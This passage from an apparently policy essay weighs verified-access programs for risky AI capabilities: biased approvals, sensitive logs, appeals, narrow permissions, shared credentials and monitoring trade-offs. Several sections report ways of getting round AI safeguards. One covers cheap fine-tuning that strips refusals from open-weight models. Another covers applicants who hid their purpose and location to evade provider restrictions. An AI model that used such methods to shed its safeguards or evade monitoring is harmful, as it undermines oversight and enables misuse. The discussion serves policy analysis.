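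The programs' limits on individuals and regions already favor some people over others, and Google also tells applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of Anthropic's help page for its cyber program, warned that Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake.

Defenders of verified access can fairly reply that the alternative is often no access for anyone. Anthropic's Defense tier also admits bug hunters who have no employer, and a provider that can't judge a small institute in Maiduguri could ask a larger university that works with it about it.

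These are good answers for one person, but they don't show whether the whole process is biased. To show that, providers would have to publish approval rates by country and type of applicant, which would reveal little to an attacker.

### Sensitive evidence in the logs

Verified users tend to have unusually sensitive material. A threat analyst's malware sample may contain stolen patient records, and an extremism researcher's notes may identify a source who would be killed if a militant group found out. Monitoring creates another copy of this material that someone could steal or subpoena. The identity check also collects sensitive data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, for consumer accounts, Anthropic may store a scan of an ID, a photo or video, and a template of the user's face.

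Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for businesses with input from more than 100 customers. Customers keep the stored data, and by default their own staff do any human review. This could work well for a hospital, which already has people responsible for confidential records.

Letting customers do their own human review would work badly when the customer is itself the problem. If the owner of a front company is misusing the model, the reviewer may be the owner's colleague. It would also work badly for a reseller with dozens of unknown clients. The automated monitoring would still run, but a provider should probably insist on doing the human review itself for customers it knows little about, and let well-known institutions review themselves. This would give large, established institutions another advantage.

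Some evidence, such as seized abuse images, has to stay in the laboratory whatever logging policy a provider promises. An extremism researcher whose source is in danger may also do better with a weaker model on an offline computer.

### Companies as judges

OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion. Google examines an applicant's record of "ethical operations", which leaves much to its judgment. A security firm that once embarrassed Google by publishing a flaw might reasonably worry about how Google would judge its record. Both are private companies with commercial interests, and their decisions can determine which hospitals get the best defenses and which scientists can use the best model.

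A company has good reasons to decide for itself. It sees misuse first, it can close an account within minutes, and people will blame it if an approved user causes a disaster. The order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that government control isn't obviously better.

The more serious problem is that applicants have little recourse. Companies could tell rejected applicants about missing documents and weak evidence of employment, as the Irish regulator did with the Dutch team, while keeping their methods for detecting fraud secret. An outside panel could hear appeals. Even without the power to order immediate access, it would improve on the current system if it could require the company to reconsider and give a reason.

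### Open-weight models without safeguards

A verification program can't stop someone who doesn't need the provider's model. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer has no account to close, no log to inspect and no provider to withdraw it. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, whose benchmark included two such models that complied with at least 89% of requests. The report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones.

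Removing the safeguards can be cheap. Hadley cites research in which less than $200 of training on a single graphics card cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Researchers have since shown that targeted removal is possible on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. The largest models need more computing power than most people have at home, but someone could run one without its safeguards as a paid service.

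High compliance doesn't mean the answers are good, though. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, and the original may not have been the best model. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, which was about to become open-weight, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Verified access can still restrict that extra capability to verified users, although newer open models may have narrowed the gap.

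A closed model's answer gives attackers little extra help if a free open model already provides it. As open models improve, providers of closed models should therefore loosen their restrictions on older capabilities and keep strict checks for the newest. Otherwise they inconvenience honest users while attackers get the same help from open models.

Overly strict verification can push legitimate work onto models that nobody monitors. An extremism researcher whom every provider turns away may end up using a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, and nobody would notice if someone else in the office misused it.

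Hadley proposes that developers try to strip their own models before release and publish the results, but doesn't want to ban open models. Hadley also proposes that companies hosting stripped models at scale check their customers. These checks would catch some misuse of hosted services, but none on private computers.

### Narrower permissions

Providers can make growth safer by giving each account less access. Instead of approving someone for "biology" or "cybersecurity", they can approve a particular task, project or period. Existing programs do some of this. OpenAI's biology customers may use their access only for the research described in their application, and Fairwind's partners may give Gemini for cyber only to internal security teams. Anthropic tells organizations to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to give no special access to employees who don't need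 it.

Narrow permissions make each stolen account less useful to the thief, though they don't reduce the number of accounts stolen. If only one stolen account in ten allowed what the thief wanted to do, the 190 takeovers would produce about 19 serious problems. The real benefit would be smaller because thieves would look for the most valuable accounts.

The provider also has to recognize when a user leaves the approved task, which is hard in malware analysis because defenders and attackers need many of the same answers. Narrow permissions frustrate people whose work changes. An incident responder, for example, can't wait two weeks for a new approval while an attacker is in the network.

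### Credentials that several providers accept

A researcher who wants to use three companies' models now has to persuade each company separately. A university or professional body could instead issue a digital credential confirming that the researcher works there on a particular project. Each AI company would check the credential and decide what access to give.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system for AI agents that act on a person's behalf. The system separates *authentication*, which confirms who someone is, from *authorization*, which sets what that person may do. *Auditability* lets others check that nobody has altered the credentials. The design extends login standards that websites already use. Verified professionals would need a different system, because the issuer would be vouching for their work instead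 of giving instructions to an agent. The separation is still useful because a university could confirm who is on its staff, and an AI company could set their access based on what it knows about its model's capabilities.

A shared credential could help a small institute, which would have to prove itself only once. It could also protect privacy, since a company might learn that an applicant is a licensed psychologist without seeing a passport. If a university withdrew someone's credential when they left, every company could cut off their access the same day.

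But mistakes would also spread. If three companies screen separately and each misses 5% of attackers, an attacker who tries all three has about a 14% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the checks are independent. With one shared check, the chance falls to 5%, but an attacker who passes gets into all three. Someone wrongly rejected would also be shut out of all three. Companies could limit the damage by accepting several issuers and doing a short check of their own.

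Extremism research would need an issuer that understands the field. One candidate is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which sponsored Jihadology's login. Heath reports that nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies have joined it. But technology companies founded the forum, so researchers who criticize those companies might prefer a group of universities.

### Watching what people do

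Monitoring can catch a liar, a thief and an honest employee who later turns malicious, because it doesn't depend on what the provider believed when it granted access. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Monitoring therefore finds a lot of misuse, but the figure doesn't measure how much goes undetected.

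A provider can also stop serving someone without knowing what they intend. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the scientists' attempts to hide their purpose and get around geographic restrictions were reason enough for Anthropic to stop serving them. Some may have hidden their location only because Anthropic doesn't serve their country.

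False alarms are the main difficulty. If monitoring catches 80% of the 195 misused accounts in the example over a year and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the provider gets about 156 correct flags and 947 false ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. Closing every flagged account would cut off hundreds of legitimate users, many of them probably the analysts who do the most alarming work. Temporarily pausing the account and calling the user's employer on a number the provider already has would stop most thieves and delay an honest analyst by an afternoon.
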